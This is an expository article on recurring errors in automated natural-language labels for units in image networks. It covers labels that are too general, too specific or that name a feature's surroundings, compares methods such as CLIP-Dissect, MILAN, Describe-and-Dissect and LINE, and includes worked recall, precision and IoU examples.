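# Characteristic errors in automated descriptions of image-model units

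## How units in image models are described automatically

An image model is a neural network that takes in a picture and produces an output, such as the name of an object or an answer to a question. It computes this output through many intermediate layers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, want to know what the parts of those layers respond to, but a large network has too many parts for people to inspect one at a time. Since 2017, they have therefore written programs that inspect the parts and give each a short description, such as "dog" or "striped textures". These descriptions are useful, but a fair number are misleading, and the same kinds of errors recur. Most of these errors result from how the programs produce the descriptions.

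A *unit* is a part of a network that gives one number per image. The simplest unit is a single neuron. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, the unit is usually a channel, the output of one filter. A channel gives one number per location, and researchers average these when they need a single number. Recent work also labels the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the numbers in a layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and each entry is a feature. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, allow any function that turns the network's input into one number, including a weighted mix of neurons. A unit's number for an image is its *activation*, and the text that a program assigns to the unit is its *label*, or description.

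### From activations to a label

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit in a scene-classification network that activates on grass only when animals are nearby. To describe such a unit, a labelling program first runs a large collection of pictures, the *probe images*, through the network and records the unit's activation on each. It keeps the few pictures with the highest activations, the *top-activating images*, and often masks each one so that only the region where the unit responded is visible. It then generates candidate descriptions from these pictures, which here might be "grass", "cows" and "animals in a field". Finally, it scores the candidates and keeps one.

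Every step discards information. The program ignores the unit's weaker responses once it has picked the top-activating images, then discards every candidate description except the one it chooses, even if another describes a second thing the unit responds to. The methods differ mainly in where the candidate texts come from and how the program chooses among them.

### Four families of methods

The oldest family compares the unit's activation map with pictures in which people have already marked what is where. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of such pictures, Broden, with labels for objects, their parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the activation level that only 0.5% of all image locations exceed, enlarged the unit's map to the size of the picture, and treated everything above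 that level as the region the unit picks out. They compared this region with the marked region for every concept in Broden. The concept with the largest overlap became the label, provided that the overlap, as a share of the area that either region covers, was above 0.04. That is a low bar: a unit can count as a lamp detector although 95% of the combined area belongs to only one of the two regions. Bau and colleagues also note that one unit may pass the bar for several concepts, and that they kept only the top-ranked one. When they showed people the most active patches for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the raters accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth convolutional layer and 37% in the first, against 91% and 82% for labels that humans had written. (These figures cover only units that people had found interpretable to begin with.)

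Pixel-level marking is expensive, and it fixes the vocabulary in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids it by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and texts into vectors so that a picture and a fitting caption are close together. The user supplies any probe images and any *concept set*, a fixed list of words or phrases from which the label must come; Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores every image against every word, the program records the unit's average activation on every image, and the label is the word whose scores best match the activations. Matching by plain cosine similarity worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The rule they chose instead focuses on the images with high activation and scores a word $t$ by roughly $\log p(t \mid \text{active images})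 - \lambda \log p(t)$, where the second term penalizes words that fit almost any picture. The method takes about four minutes to label all units in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard classifier. In Oikarinen and Weng's own check of 500 random units, the label was a good match for 65.5% on average. But CLIP compares each word with the whole picture, so the method doesn't use where in the picture the unit responded.

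A third family of methods describes units with phrases, which can express concepts such as "grass near animals" that a single word cannot. To build MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues showed crowd workers the 15 top-activating images for each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, with the active regions marked, and asked what those regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit, the model proposes about 50 phrases, and the program chooses among them with a score of the same form as CLIP-Dissect's, which favours phrases that people would use for these images but not for just any unit. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which needs no such training. It adds crops of the most active regions to the probe images, uses an off-the-shelf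 captioning model to describe each top-activating image, and has GPT-3.5 condense the captions into five candidate phrases. An image generator then makes ten new pictures for each phrase, which are run through the network. The method selects the phrase whose pictures rank highest on the unit's activation, with an adjustment for how closely they resemble the original top-activating images. Bai and colleagues added the generated pictures to guard against coincidence, since two things that always appear together in the probe images need not appear together in a picture made from a single phrase.

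Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidate descriptions only once, after they are fixed. MAIA, introduced by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), can revise its description between tests. It uses GPT-4V, a model that handles both pictures and text, to write and run short Python programs. MAIA often begins by fetching the 15 top-activating images, forms a guess, and then requests new pictures to test it. For one unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, it tried pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. It can also edit a picture, for instance by swapping the bow tie for a plain shirt, and check whether the activation drops. For a second opinion, it can pass pictures to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has not seen the earlier experiments. Even so, Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA needed human steering to keep it from confirming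 its first guess or drawing conclusions from very few pictures, and that the editing tool sometimes failed to remove the intended object. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent that gets 25 rounds before it must give a description and a short label.

Simple methods remain in use alongside more elaborate ones. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a small language model reads a list of phrases already tried, with their scores, and proposes a new one ("red fruit", say, after strawberry and cherry have scored well). An image generator draws five pictures of the new phrase, and the unit's average activation on them becomes its score. This repeats for ten rounds by default. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. It takes up to five top-activating samples, each a picture with a question about it, and makes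 one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, with the instruction to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." and not to hedge. One unit was labelled "facing direction relations". A model then sorts held-out samples by whether they fit the sentence, which produces a score (0.8 in this case), and people lightly check the results. The units are sparse-autoencoder features in the language half of a model that answers questions about pictures, but the method applies directly to pure image networks. A label can therefore rest on only five samples, and the instruction leaves no room to mention other things that sometimes activate the unit.

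### What a label predicts

A label written by any of these programs is in effect a prediction that the unit will activate for images that fit the text and not for others. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a label more formally as a human-readable approximation of the function within the network that maps an image to the unit's activation.

Labels can be tested on new pictures, as Rott Shaham and colleagues did for 100 units from each of three networks. They collected labels from MAIA and MILAN and, for a quarter of the units, from human experts. For each label, a language model wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for pictures that should not. The researchers pooled all the prompts for a unit, and a second language model picked the seven that each label most implied and the seven it least implied. An image generator made the pictures, and the researchers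 recorded how strongly each one activated the unit. On average, MAIA's labels led to pictures with higher activations than MILAN's in all three networks, and they often did about as well as the experts' labels. Pooling the prompts can expose an incomplete label. If a unit responds to both trains and dogs but one label mentions only trains, a dog prompt written for another label can be picked as one of the seven the train label least implies, and the resulting picture can still activate the unit. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if another label mentions dogs.

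To measure how well a label predicts a unit's activations, Oikarinen and colleagues represent both as lists over the same $n$ probe images. The *activation vector* $a$ holds the unit's activation on each image. The *concept vector* $c$ holds a 1 for each image that fits the label and a 0 for the rest. (It may also hold fractions, such as the share of human raters who thought the label fitted.) The entries of $c$ can come from existing annotations, human raters or another model. Some scores also need a yes-or-no version of the activations, so let $b$ hold a 1 wherever the activation is above a chosen threshold and a 0 elsewhere. Then $\sum_i b_i c_i$ is the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label.

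In an invented example with 1,000 probe images, a unit is active on 50 images and the label "dog" fits 100. Forty images are in both groups.

| Score | Formula | Plain reading | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | $\frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i}$ | Of the images that activate the unit, the share that fit the label | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Precision | $\frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$ | Of the images that fit the label, the share that activate the unit | 40/100 = 0.40 |
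| Intersection over union (IoU) | $\frac{\sum_i b_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i + \sum_i c_i - \sum_i b_i c_i}$ | Of the images that do either, the share that do both | 40/110 = 0.36 |
| Correlation | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$ | How closely the activation rises and falls with the presence of the concept, over all images | 0.54, if activations are only 0 or 1 |

In the last formula, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. The label in the example looks good when judged on the active images, since four in five show dogs, but poor when judged on the dog pictures, since 60 of the 100 leave the unit inactive. The unit may respond only to one breed, or to dogs on snow.

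Recall and precision are easy to swap. Here the label is the prediction and the unit's activity is the target, so recall is the fraction of active images that fit the label, and precision is the fraction of images fitting the label that activate the unit. The same formulas work on pixels instead of whole images, which is how Bau and colleagues computed IoU. The first three scores depend on the activation threshold. If the threshold keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, all weaker activations are treated as inactive, whereas correlation uses the activation values directly.

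Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people the top-activating images and ask whether the text fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, because the raters never see images that fit the label but don't activate the unit. For a unit that responds only to pets, the label "animal" would pass this check perfectly. The 71% that Bau and colleagues reported for AlexNet's fifth layer comes from a check of this kind. Oikarinen and colleagues also ask that labels be checked on different images from those used to produce them, because a description can fit its own examples too well.

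### What a label leaves out

All four scores concern how pictures activate a unit, not how the unit affects the network's output. Later layers may give a unit's activation a large weight or almost none, and a label with perfect scores would be the same either way. Hernandez and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the image regions that activate a unit most, from which MILAN generates its descriptions, do not completely characterise the unit's function in the wider network.

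To learn what effect a unit has, one has to interfere with it. Naghashyar and colleagues did this separately from the labelling, by removing a unit's contribution from the network's internal state while the network answered questions. Removing a unit that they associated with the relation "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on test items about that relation and by 0.1 points on general questions about pictures. Removing random units from the same layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. These results are decent evidence, which GPT-4o-mini's description could not have supplied, that the network uses this particular unit for this relation, although the researchers say the causal claim needs more detailed tests.

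Even as predictions of which images activate a unit, labels fail in five recurring ways. A label can be too general, covering many images that don't activate the unit, or too specific, missing many that do. It can name an object's usual surroundings when the unit responds to the object itself. A polysemantic unit, one that responds to two or more unrelated things, may get a label that names only one of them or a vague phrase meant to cover them all. Because most methods use the top-activating images, a label may fit the strongest responses but not the weaker ones, which are far more numerous. Finally, the concept may come from the labelling tool itself, through its word list, the choice of probe images, or the tendencies of the model that wrote the description.

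## Labels that are too general or too specific

A unit's label is right, at least for the probe images used, if the images that fit it are the same ones that activate the unit. A label is *too general* when it fits every image that activates the unit and others as well, as "animal" does for a unit that responds only to dogs. Such a label has perfect recall but imperfect precision. A label is *too specific* when every image it fits activates the unit but other images do too, as with "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is not. Oikarinen and colleagues, who give both examples, call the general label a superset of the unit's true concept and the specific one a subset.

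They illustrate this with a small hypothetical example. Six probe images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit activates only on the three pets.

| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
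| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and even "cat", which misses two of the three active images. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU, but IoU doesn't show whether a wrong label is too broad or too narrow. A label with an IoU of 0.5 may be twice as broad as the unit's trigger or half as broad, and recall and precision are needed to tell which.

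Some researchers use the F1-score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Naghashyar and colleagues based their validation score on it, and the 0.8 they report for "facing direction relations" is the same as the F1-score of "dog" for the pets unit. Their label may well be right, but a label can score 0.8 and still have an error as large as the omission of cats from "dog".

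These definitions also depend on the probe images. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" and "pet" would fit the same three pictures, and both would get perfect scores on every measure.

### Do other errors reduce to these two?

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real labelling failures are closely connected to one of these two errors. They count any text as a concept, including a narrow phrase such as "flying bird" or an alternative such as "water OR river". Some concept therefore describes whatever triggers a unit, however odd, and a label can be broader or narrower than that concept. The label "bird" is too general for a unit that responds to birds only in flight, while a label that names only one of the two things a polysemantic unit responds to is too specific. They also treat labels based on spurious correlations as too general, because all the top-activating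 images share the labelled concept but many other images with that concept leave the unit inactive.

The argument is weakest for spurious correlations. Suppose a unit responds to boats but is labeled "water" because its top-activating images all show boats at sea. As Oikarinen and colleagues would expect, many images of lakes without boats fit the label and don't activate the unit. But a boat on a trailer activates the unit and doesn't fit the label. "Water" is a superset of what activates the unit only if every boat in the probe images is afloat. In general, the label and the trigger only partly overlap, so the label is both too general and too specific.

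Bai and colleagues list a unit in the third layer of ResNet-50 (Neuron 515) among the failures of their method, Describe-and-Dissect. They think the unit probably responds to animal ears. The method's label was too general because it left out the ears, and too specific because it wrongly added that the animals were resting. If so, the label excludes an alert dog with its ears up, which should activate the unit, and includes a sleeping animal with its ears hidden, which should not.

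What survives is a claim about single images. Any image on which label and unit disagree either activates the unit without fitting the label or fits the label without activating the unit. There is no third kind of disagreement, and IoU splits into two parts accordingly:

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1\right) + \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)$$

The first bracket is the number of active images the label misses, divided by the number it gets right. The second is the number of images it wrongly includes, divided by the same number. In the earlier invented example, the unit is active on 50 images, "dog" fits 100, and 40 are in both groups. The brackets are 10/40 = 0.25 and 60/40 = 1.5, which gives an IoU of 1/2.75, or 0.36. Most of the error comes from images the label wrongly includes, and the rest from active images it misses.

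The reduction therefore works for scoring labels, since a score that reacts to both kinds of error will register any disagreement. It is less helpful for repairing them. If "animal" is too general, a more specific word might fix it, and if "black cat" is too specific, a more general one might. But neither change would fix "water" as a label for the boat unit, because the narrower "lake" and the broader "outdoor scene" are still about the wrong thing.

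### How summarising produces general labels

Describe-and-Dissect can produce an overly broad label even when no step goes obviously wrong. GPT-3.5 has to find a short phrase that fits the captions of all the top-activating images. The more varied the captions, the fewer details they share, and the broader the phrase must be. The captions also have less in common than the pictures do. If every picture shows a pair of ears but the captions describe a dog on a rug and a cat on a sofa, GPT-3.5 can mention animals in its summary but cannot recover the ears.

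The wording of the instructions also tends to make labels more general. Bai and colleagues first have GPT-3.5 rewrite each caption as a simple label that "deletes any unnecessary details". They then ask for a label of one to five words that can represent "most, not necessarily all, of the conceptual similarities" in the captions. Both instructions are sensible, because the captions contain a lot of clutter and one odd picture should not ruin a label. But a detail that looks unnecessary in one caption may be what the unit responds to, and at that stage GPT-3.5 has no information about the unit beyond the text.

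The prompt also includes two worked examples. In one, the captions describe a girl on a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman, a red dress, a red Camaro and a red spool of cable, and the sample answer is "red-themed scenes". In the other, the answer "multicolored textiles" covers four plain or patterned backgrounds and a white windmill with a red door. Labels that the method later produced for ResNet-50 include "blue-themed scenes", "green-themed imagery" and "yellow-themed flora and patterns", which appear to follow the first example. They may still be correct, since early layers contain many colour detectors, but the words "scenes" and "imagery" don't help distinguish one picture from another.

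When the captions have little in common, the summariser can most easily satisfy its instructions with a vague phrase. Bai and colleagues report that the method defaults to generic labels, such as "patterned items", for uninterpretable or polysemantic units. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether the unit responds to patterns in general or the summariser found nothing more specific.

How much of this is due to the wording is uncertain. Bai and colleagues did not compare different phrasings of the prompt. They did swap the summarising model while labelling 26 units in the final layer of ResNet-50, where each unit stands for a known class, so that the class name can serve as the correct label. On a text-similarity measure on which identical texts score 1, the labels averaged 0.14 with GPT-3.5, 0.45 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.47 with Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta. The choice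 of summariser therefore seems to matter a lot. (I would be careful with the size of the effect, one might say, because the GPT-3.5 version averaged 0.46 over all 1,000 units in that layer.)

### A constant label that beat every method

A vague label can even look like the best one, depending on how one checks it. One common check compares a method's labels with people's descriptions of the same units. Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on a collection of such descriptions, MILANNOTATIONS, which has three for each unit, each by a different person. Bai and colleagues used this collection to compare Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN and CLIP-Dissect on 103 units from the four intermediate layers of ResNet-152, choosing only units for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar. As a baseline, they also gave every unit the same label, "depictions".

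The table shows the average similarity to the human descriptions on three measures. CLIP and MPNet turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors' directions, while BERTScore matches the texts word by word.

| Label | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
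| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Human descriptions of the same unit, compared with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

The constant label won on all three averages, although it carries no information about any unit. (In the last of the four layers, Describe-and-Dissect was slightly ahead of it on two measures.)

Bai and colleagues blame noise in the human descriptions. People who looked at the same unit often described it quite differently, as the bottom row shows, and a generic word is moderately close to all of their descriptions. On MPNet, "depictions" was about twice as close to the human descriptions as they were to one another.

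This result has a geometric explanation. If three descriptions are vectors of equal length, with a cosine similarity of $\rho$ between each pair, a vector in their average direction has a similarity of $\sqrt{(1+2\rho)/3}$ to each of them. With $\rho = 0.12$, roughly the MPNet figure, this is 0.64. A text in the middle would thus be far closer to all three descriptions than they are to each other, even if nobody would ever write it. "Depictions" is far from this ideal because the same word has to serve for 103 units, but it needs an average similarity of only 0.12 to be as close to the descriptions as they are to each other.

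Bai and colleagues conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is too unreliable for comparing methods. Their own method came last on MPNet, which gave them some interest in that conclusion, but a benchmark has a serious problem if giving every unit the same description wins. Oikarinen and colleagues object to this type of check because it assumes that each unit has a single correct description, which they doubt for polysemantic units and for units that respond to graphical patterns with no obvious name.

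MILAN learned to imitate these descriptions, so its labels may contain the same noise. Bai and colleagues tested how well labels help find a unit that can recognise a new class. For each class in three other image collections, they picked the unit in the fourth layer of ResNet-50 whose label was closest to the class name, and measured how well its activation separated that class from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the units picked using MILAN's labels scored 0.59, 0.65 and 0.65, while those picked using Describe-and-Dissect's labels scored 0.70, 0.74 and 0.71. Bai and colleagues suspect that MILAN's labels are too generic to identify the right unit.

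Zaigrajew and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that MILAN's descriptions are overly "crisp" and often fail to capture broad concepts. Their main comparison of methods leaves MILAN out, so Bai and colleagues have the better evidence. That evidence is indirect, because a label that is simply wrong would also lead to a poor unit. MILAN's labels could be too general for some units and too specific for others. Settling the matter would require counting how many images fit MILAN's labels and how many of those activate the units.

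### How labels become too specific

The simplest cause of narrow labels is a shortage of images. Suppose a unit responds equally to dogs and cats, and two thirds of the pets in the probe images are dogs. If a program uses five active images picked at random, there is a 13% chance that all five show dogs, and "dog" will seem to fit perfectly. With fifteen images, the chance falls to about 0.2%. But real programs pick the images with the strongest responses, not a random sample, so if the unit responds a little more strongly to dogs, fifteen images may contain no more cats than five.

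Captions add a second problem, because a captioning model describes a picture rather than what the unit responded to in it. When Bai and colleagues removed the summarising step and used the raw captions as candidate labels, one unit that seems to respond to the colour orange was labelled "pile of oranges", which suited only one of the images on display. Summarising is therefore necessary, even though it risks making labels vague. It also doesn't entirely prevent overly specific labels. For Layer 3, Neuron 106, the full method still picked out one specific element of the top-activating images when the common theme was less obvious.

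Instructions can also push towards narrow labels. In a study of networks that classify satellite images, Bai and colleagues added "Be confident and do not be vague" to the prompt. The prompt also asked for a label that represents most of the similarities, so the label had to be both general and definite. Naghashyar and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to hedge, which probably has a similar effect. When the evidence supports only a vague description, a model can follow such instructions only by inventing detail.

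A specific label also tends to sound more insightful than a general one, which makes it easy to accept without a test. Bai and colleagues, for instance, defend using whole pictures alongside crops by citing Neuron 64 in Layer 1. Crops alone suggested "blue", and adding whole pictures brought out an "aquatic" concept, which they consider an improvement. They may be right, but the unit is in the earliest of the four layers, where they expect simple, low-level concepts, and most underwater pictures are blue. If a blue car or a blue wall activates the unit just as strongly, "aquatic" is too specific and "blue" was the right label.

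### Choosing among candidate labels

The rule for choosing among candidate labels can favour broad or narrow ones. In CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, this preference is set by the number $\lambda$ in the score, $\log p(t \mid \text{active images}) - \lambda \log p(t)$. The pets example shows its effect if the two probabilities are treated as the share of active images and the share of all images that fit the label. At $\lambda = 0$ the score depends only on recall, and "animal" ties with "pet". Between 0 and 1, "pet" scores highest. At 1 the score ranks labels by precision, so "dog" and "cat" tie with "pet", and above 1 the rarest label, "cat", scores highest. The real methods use graded probabilities, so the boundaries will lie elsewhere, but the trade-off is the same. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores of this form can fail to penalise overly broad labels when $\lambda$ is small, and they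 advise against relying on them because the right setting is hard to know in advance.

Describe-and-Dissect instead tests its five candidates on generated pictures, ten for each, and ranks all fifty by how strongly they activate the unit. For each candidate it takes the five best ranks, squares them and averages the squares, so that a picture in 20th place costs a hundred times as much as one in second place. It then puts the candidates in order and computes

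$$\text{score}_j = (5 - r_j) \cdot s_j$$

where $r_j$ is the candidate's place in that order (1 is best) and $s_j$ is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between its generated pictures and the unit's top-activating images. The best-placed candidate thus has its similarity multiplied by 4, the next by 3, and the last by 0. The runner-up can overtake the leader only if its pictures are more than a third more similar to the originals.

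Testing candidate labels on generated pictures works against vague ones, because an image generator can draw almost anything for a vague phrase, and most of the results will leave the unit inactive. For Neuron 312 in Layer 2 of ResNet-50, the first candidate was "Visual Elements", which fits any picture. After the test, the method chose "colorful festive settings" instead. According to the project page for *Describe-and-Dissect*, this step removes vague and spuriously correlated concepts. The new label is more informative, but the example doesn't establish that "festive" belongs in it. That would require showing that colourful pictures with nothing festive in them activate the unit less than festive ones do.

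To measure the benefit, Bai and colleagues had people rate the first candidate and the selected label from 1 to 5 for 50 random units from each of four layers. They collected 400 ratings.

| Layer | First candidate | Selected label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.13 |
| All | 3.84 | 3.97 |

An overall gain of 0.13 on a five-point scale is small. Bai and colleagues give no margin of error for it, but the margins in their main rating study imply that individual ratings scatter by about 0.9 points. With 400 ratings, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 0.07 to 0.09, so the gain is probably real but not firmly established. The researchers suggest that Layer 1 showed no gain because its units detect simple things, which leaves little difference between the candidates. The exact selection formula hardly matters. In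 a separate comparison, three versions received average ratings between 3.91 and 3.95, and the simplest, a plain average of the ranks, did best.

The ratings may also understate how much selection helps with vague labels. In their main study, Bai and colleagues showed raters ten top-activating images and asked whether the label accurately described most of them. "Visual Elements" technically passes that test. If the ablation used the same question, raters could mark the label down for being uninformative, but they saw no images that would show it was too broad.

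Selection offers much less protection against narrow labels. Generated pictures of dogs would activate the pets unit as reliably as generated pictures of pets, and if the unit responds more strongly to dogs than to cats, "dog" would score higher than the correct label. The similarity term helps a little, since pictures of dogs will not closely resemble the cats among the top-activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues see this as a general weakness of testing on generated pictures, which shows whether things that fit the label activate the unit but not what else does. They suggest using generated pictures to measure precision only and combining the result with a measurement of recall on existing images.

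LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, includes a step to counter labels that are too narrow. After the last round of proposals, the language model receives the three best-scoring phrases and suggests a broader one that covers them, such as "physical exercise" for a unit whose candidates include "weightlifting". The broader phrase is then ranked with the others by average activation, which puts it at a disadvantage. If pictures of "red fruit" are a mixture of strawberries and cherries, their average activation will normally fall between the averages for the two fruits, so the higher-scoring fruit will still rank above the broad phrase. The broad phrase can still come first if the generator puts several fruits in one picture, or by chance, which is a real possibility with only five pictures per phrase.

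The published results are compatible with this worry. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with Describe-and-Dissect on 100 units per network, using two scores. The first measures how much more strongly generated pictures of the label activate the unit than ordinary pictures do, which according to Oikarinen and colleagues favours labels that are too specific. The second is the correlation between the unit's activations and how well each image fits the label, as judged by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. This score penalises errors in both directions. On two networks trained on ImageNet, which contains mostly pictures of objects, LINE scored higher on both. On two networks trained to recognise scenes, LINE scored clearly higher on generated pictures, but Describe-and-Dissect had the higher correlation, by about a quarter on ResNet-18 and by more than half on ResNet-50. The results vary widely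 from unit to unit, and a label can have a low correlation for reasons other than narrowness. Still, one would expect narrow labels to lower the correlation most on scenes, since a kitchen or a street can look so many different ways.

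## Labels that name the surroundings instead of the feature

When a unit that responds to boats is labelled "water", the label names the *surroundings* of the trigger, meaning something that accompanies the trigger in the probe images but doesn't cause the activation. A broader or narrower word for water wouldn't fix this error. Removing the water from a picture and leaving the boat would barely change the unit's activation, while removing the boat and leaving the water would lower it. The surroundings can be a background, a second object, a colour or a pose, and in models that answer questions about pictures they can be the wording of the question.

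### Three units with the same top-activating images

Suppose a network is trained to recognise boats, and the ten top-activating images for one of its units all show boats at sea. At least three kinds of unit could have these top images. A boat unit responds to boats wherever they are, so the label "water" is wrong. A water unit responds to water, so "water" is right. The network could use such a unit because water is good evidence for boats, and the unit's top images will mostly show boats if most of the water in the probe images has boats on it. A boat-on-water unit responds only to the combination, so "boat" and "water" are each too general. The three units respond differently only to images that show boats without water or water without boats.

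| Picture | Boat unit | Water unit | Boat-on-water unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat at sea | active | active | active |
| Boat on a trailer | active | inactive | inactive |
| Sea without boats | inactive | active | inactive |

A label that names a background can be correct. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) grouped a network's internal representations of a single class into clusters meant to correspond to concepts. For the class "flamingo" in VGG16, an older convolutional network, the five clusters were roughly the body, wing feathers, legs, head and neck, and water. For "Model T", VGG16's clusters included trees and street, and ResNet-50's included sky and ground. These are clusters rather than single units, and their names are the researchers' rough interpretations, but they make it plausible that some units in a bird classifier respond to water.

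Some units respond to a combination of object and surroundings, such as Hernandez and colleagues' unit that activates on grass only when animals are nearby. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes what may be another. Its method trains a network so that one axis of a layer, which is a unit in the sense used here, represents a chosen concept. The images that most activated the "airplane" axis generally had a blue background with a white or grey object in the middle, which the researchers interpret as a primitive approximation of an airplane. If they are right, "sky" and "airplane" are both poor labels, and a white yacht on a blue sea might also activate the unit.

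### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 probe images, 50 show boats, 45 of them on water and 5 in dry dock. The boat unit is active on exactly these 50. Water appears in 200 images, 155 of them without a boat.

| Label | Images that fit | Active images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water | 200 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.22 |
| boat | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
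| boat on water | 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

"Water" has good recall but very poor precision. Showing people the top-activating images would not catch this error because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, it measures only recall. If the top ten images all show boats at sea, "water" fits every one. This can happen by chance even if the unit responds equally to all boats. Ten images picked at random from the 50 active ones have a 31% chance of including no dry dock, and fifteen have a 15% chance. The chance is much higher if the unit responds slightly more to boats at sea, perhaps because a hull stands out against water.

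The low precision comes entirely from the 155 images of water without boats. If the probe set included none of these, "water" would have a precision of 1 and an IoU of 0.9. Only the five dry-dock images distinguish "boat" from "boat on water". Without them, both labels would score perfectly, and no calculation on the remaining images could show which was right.

### How the surroundings get into a label

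This error arises most directly when a captioning model writes the label, because such a model describes whatever is in the picture. Bai and colleagues think these models tend to name things irrelevant to the unit's activation, and contrast them with methods that use a fixed concept set, such as CLIP-Dissect. The contrast seems overstated, since CLIP also judges whole pictures and CLIP-Dissect's usual word list presumably includes words for surroundings, such as "water".

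What might protect CLIP-Dissect is its scoring rule, $\log p(t \mid \text{active images}) - \lambda \log p(t)$, though not for a reassuring reason. Suppose the program looks only at the ten pictures of boats at sea. "Boat" and "water" both fit all ten, so the first term is zero for both and the second decides. With $\lambda = 1$, "boat" scores $-\log 0.05 = 3.0$ and "water" scores $-\log 0.2 = 1.6$. The rule picks "boat", which is correct for the boat unit. But it would also pick "boat" for a water unit with the same ten pictures, simply because boats are rarer than water. (The actual method weights images by activation instead of cutting the list off at ten, so weaker responses can help a little.)

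Bai and colleagues document a case of this error in their own method, Describe-and-Dissect. They think Neuron 1880 in Layer 4 of ResNet-50 responds to something like line patterns, but the lines in its top-activating images are part of natural scenery and other things, and the method failed to pick them out. The method made a similar error with the animal-ears unit, which it labelled as "resting" animals, naming a pose that accompanied the ears.

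### Showing where the unit responded

A convolutional channel gives one number per location, so a program can check whether the unit was active over the boat or over the sea. Network Dissection and MILAN both use this information. If the active regions cover hulls and sails, they will overlap very little with the water, and a program that compares regions will normally reject the label "water".

An activation map is less helpful for units that respond to combinations, because it shows where the unit responded, which isn't always where all the causes of the response are. In a deep layer, a unit's activation at one location depends on a large part of the picture. A boat-on-water unit may therefore be active only over the boat even though its response depends on the water too, and a label based on the active region would be "boat". With the grass unit, the map would cover the grass and leave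 out the animals.

Some units have no activation map of the picture. The features that Naghashyar and colleagues label, for example, can be active on words as well as on pieces of the image. In place of a map, the researchers overlay the picture with heatmaps from attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the input to another. They report, as an early result, that the overlays typically raise the labels' F1-score by about 0.2.

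To choose the heads, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) run the model once normally and once with the picture's representation replaced by an average over many other pictures. They then use gradients to estimate how much the resulting change in each head affects the unit. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* gives the full calculation. It takes the absolute value of each head's estimated effect before averaging, so a head that suppresses the unit can rank as high as one that activates it. The heatmap could then highlight a part of the picture that lowers the activation. In their examples, the top-ranked heads attend to sensible regions and the bottom-ranked ones don't, which is somewhat reassuring.

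The gain of 0.2 is weak evidence that heatmaps improve the labels. Both papers report it in an identical sentence, without the number of units or the spread. The model that checks the label against held-out samples also receives the heatmaps, so part of the gain may come from easier checking rather than better labels. For example, a model can confirm the label "boat" more easily if the heatmap highlights a boat. A fairer test would be to write labels with and without heatmaps and check both sets on plain pictures.

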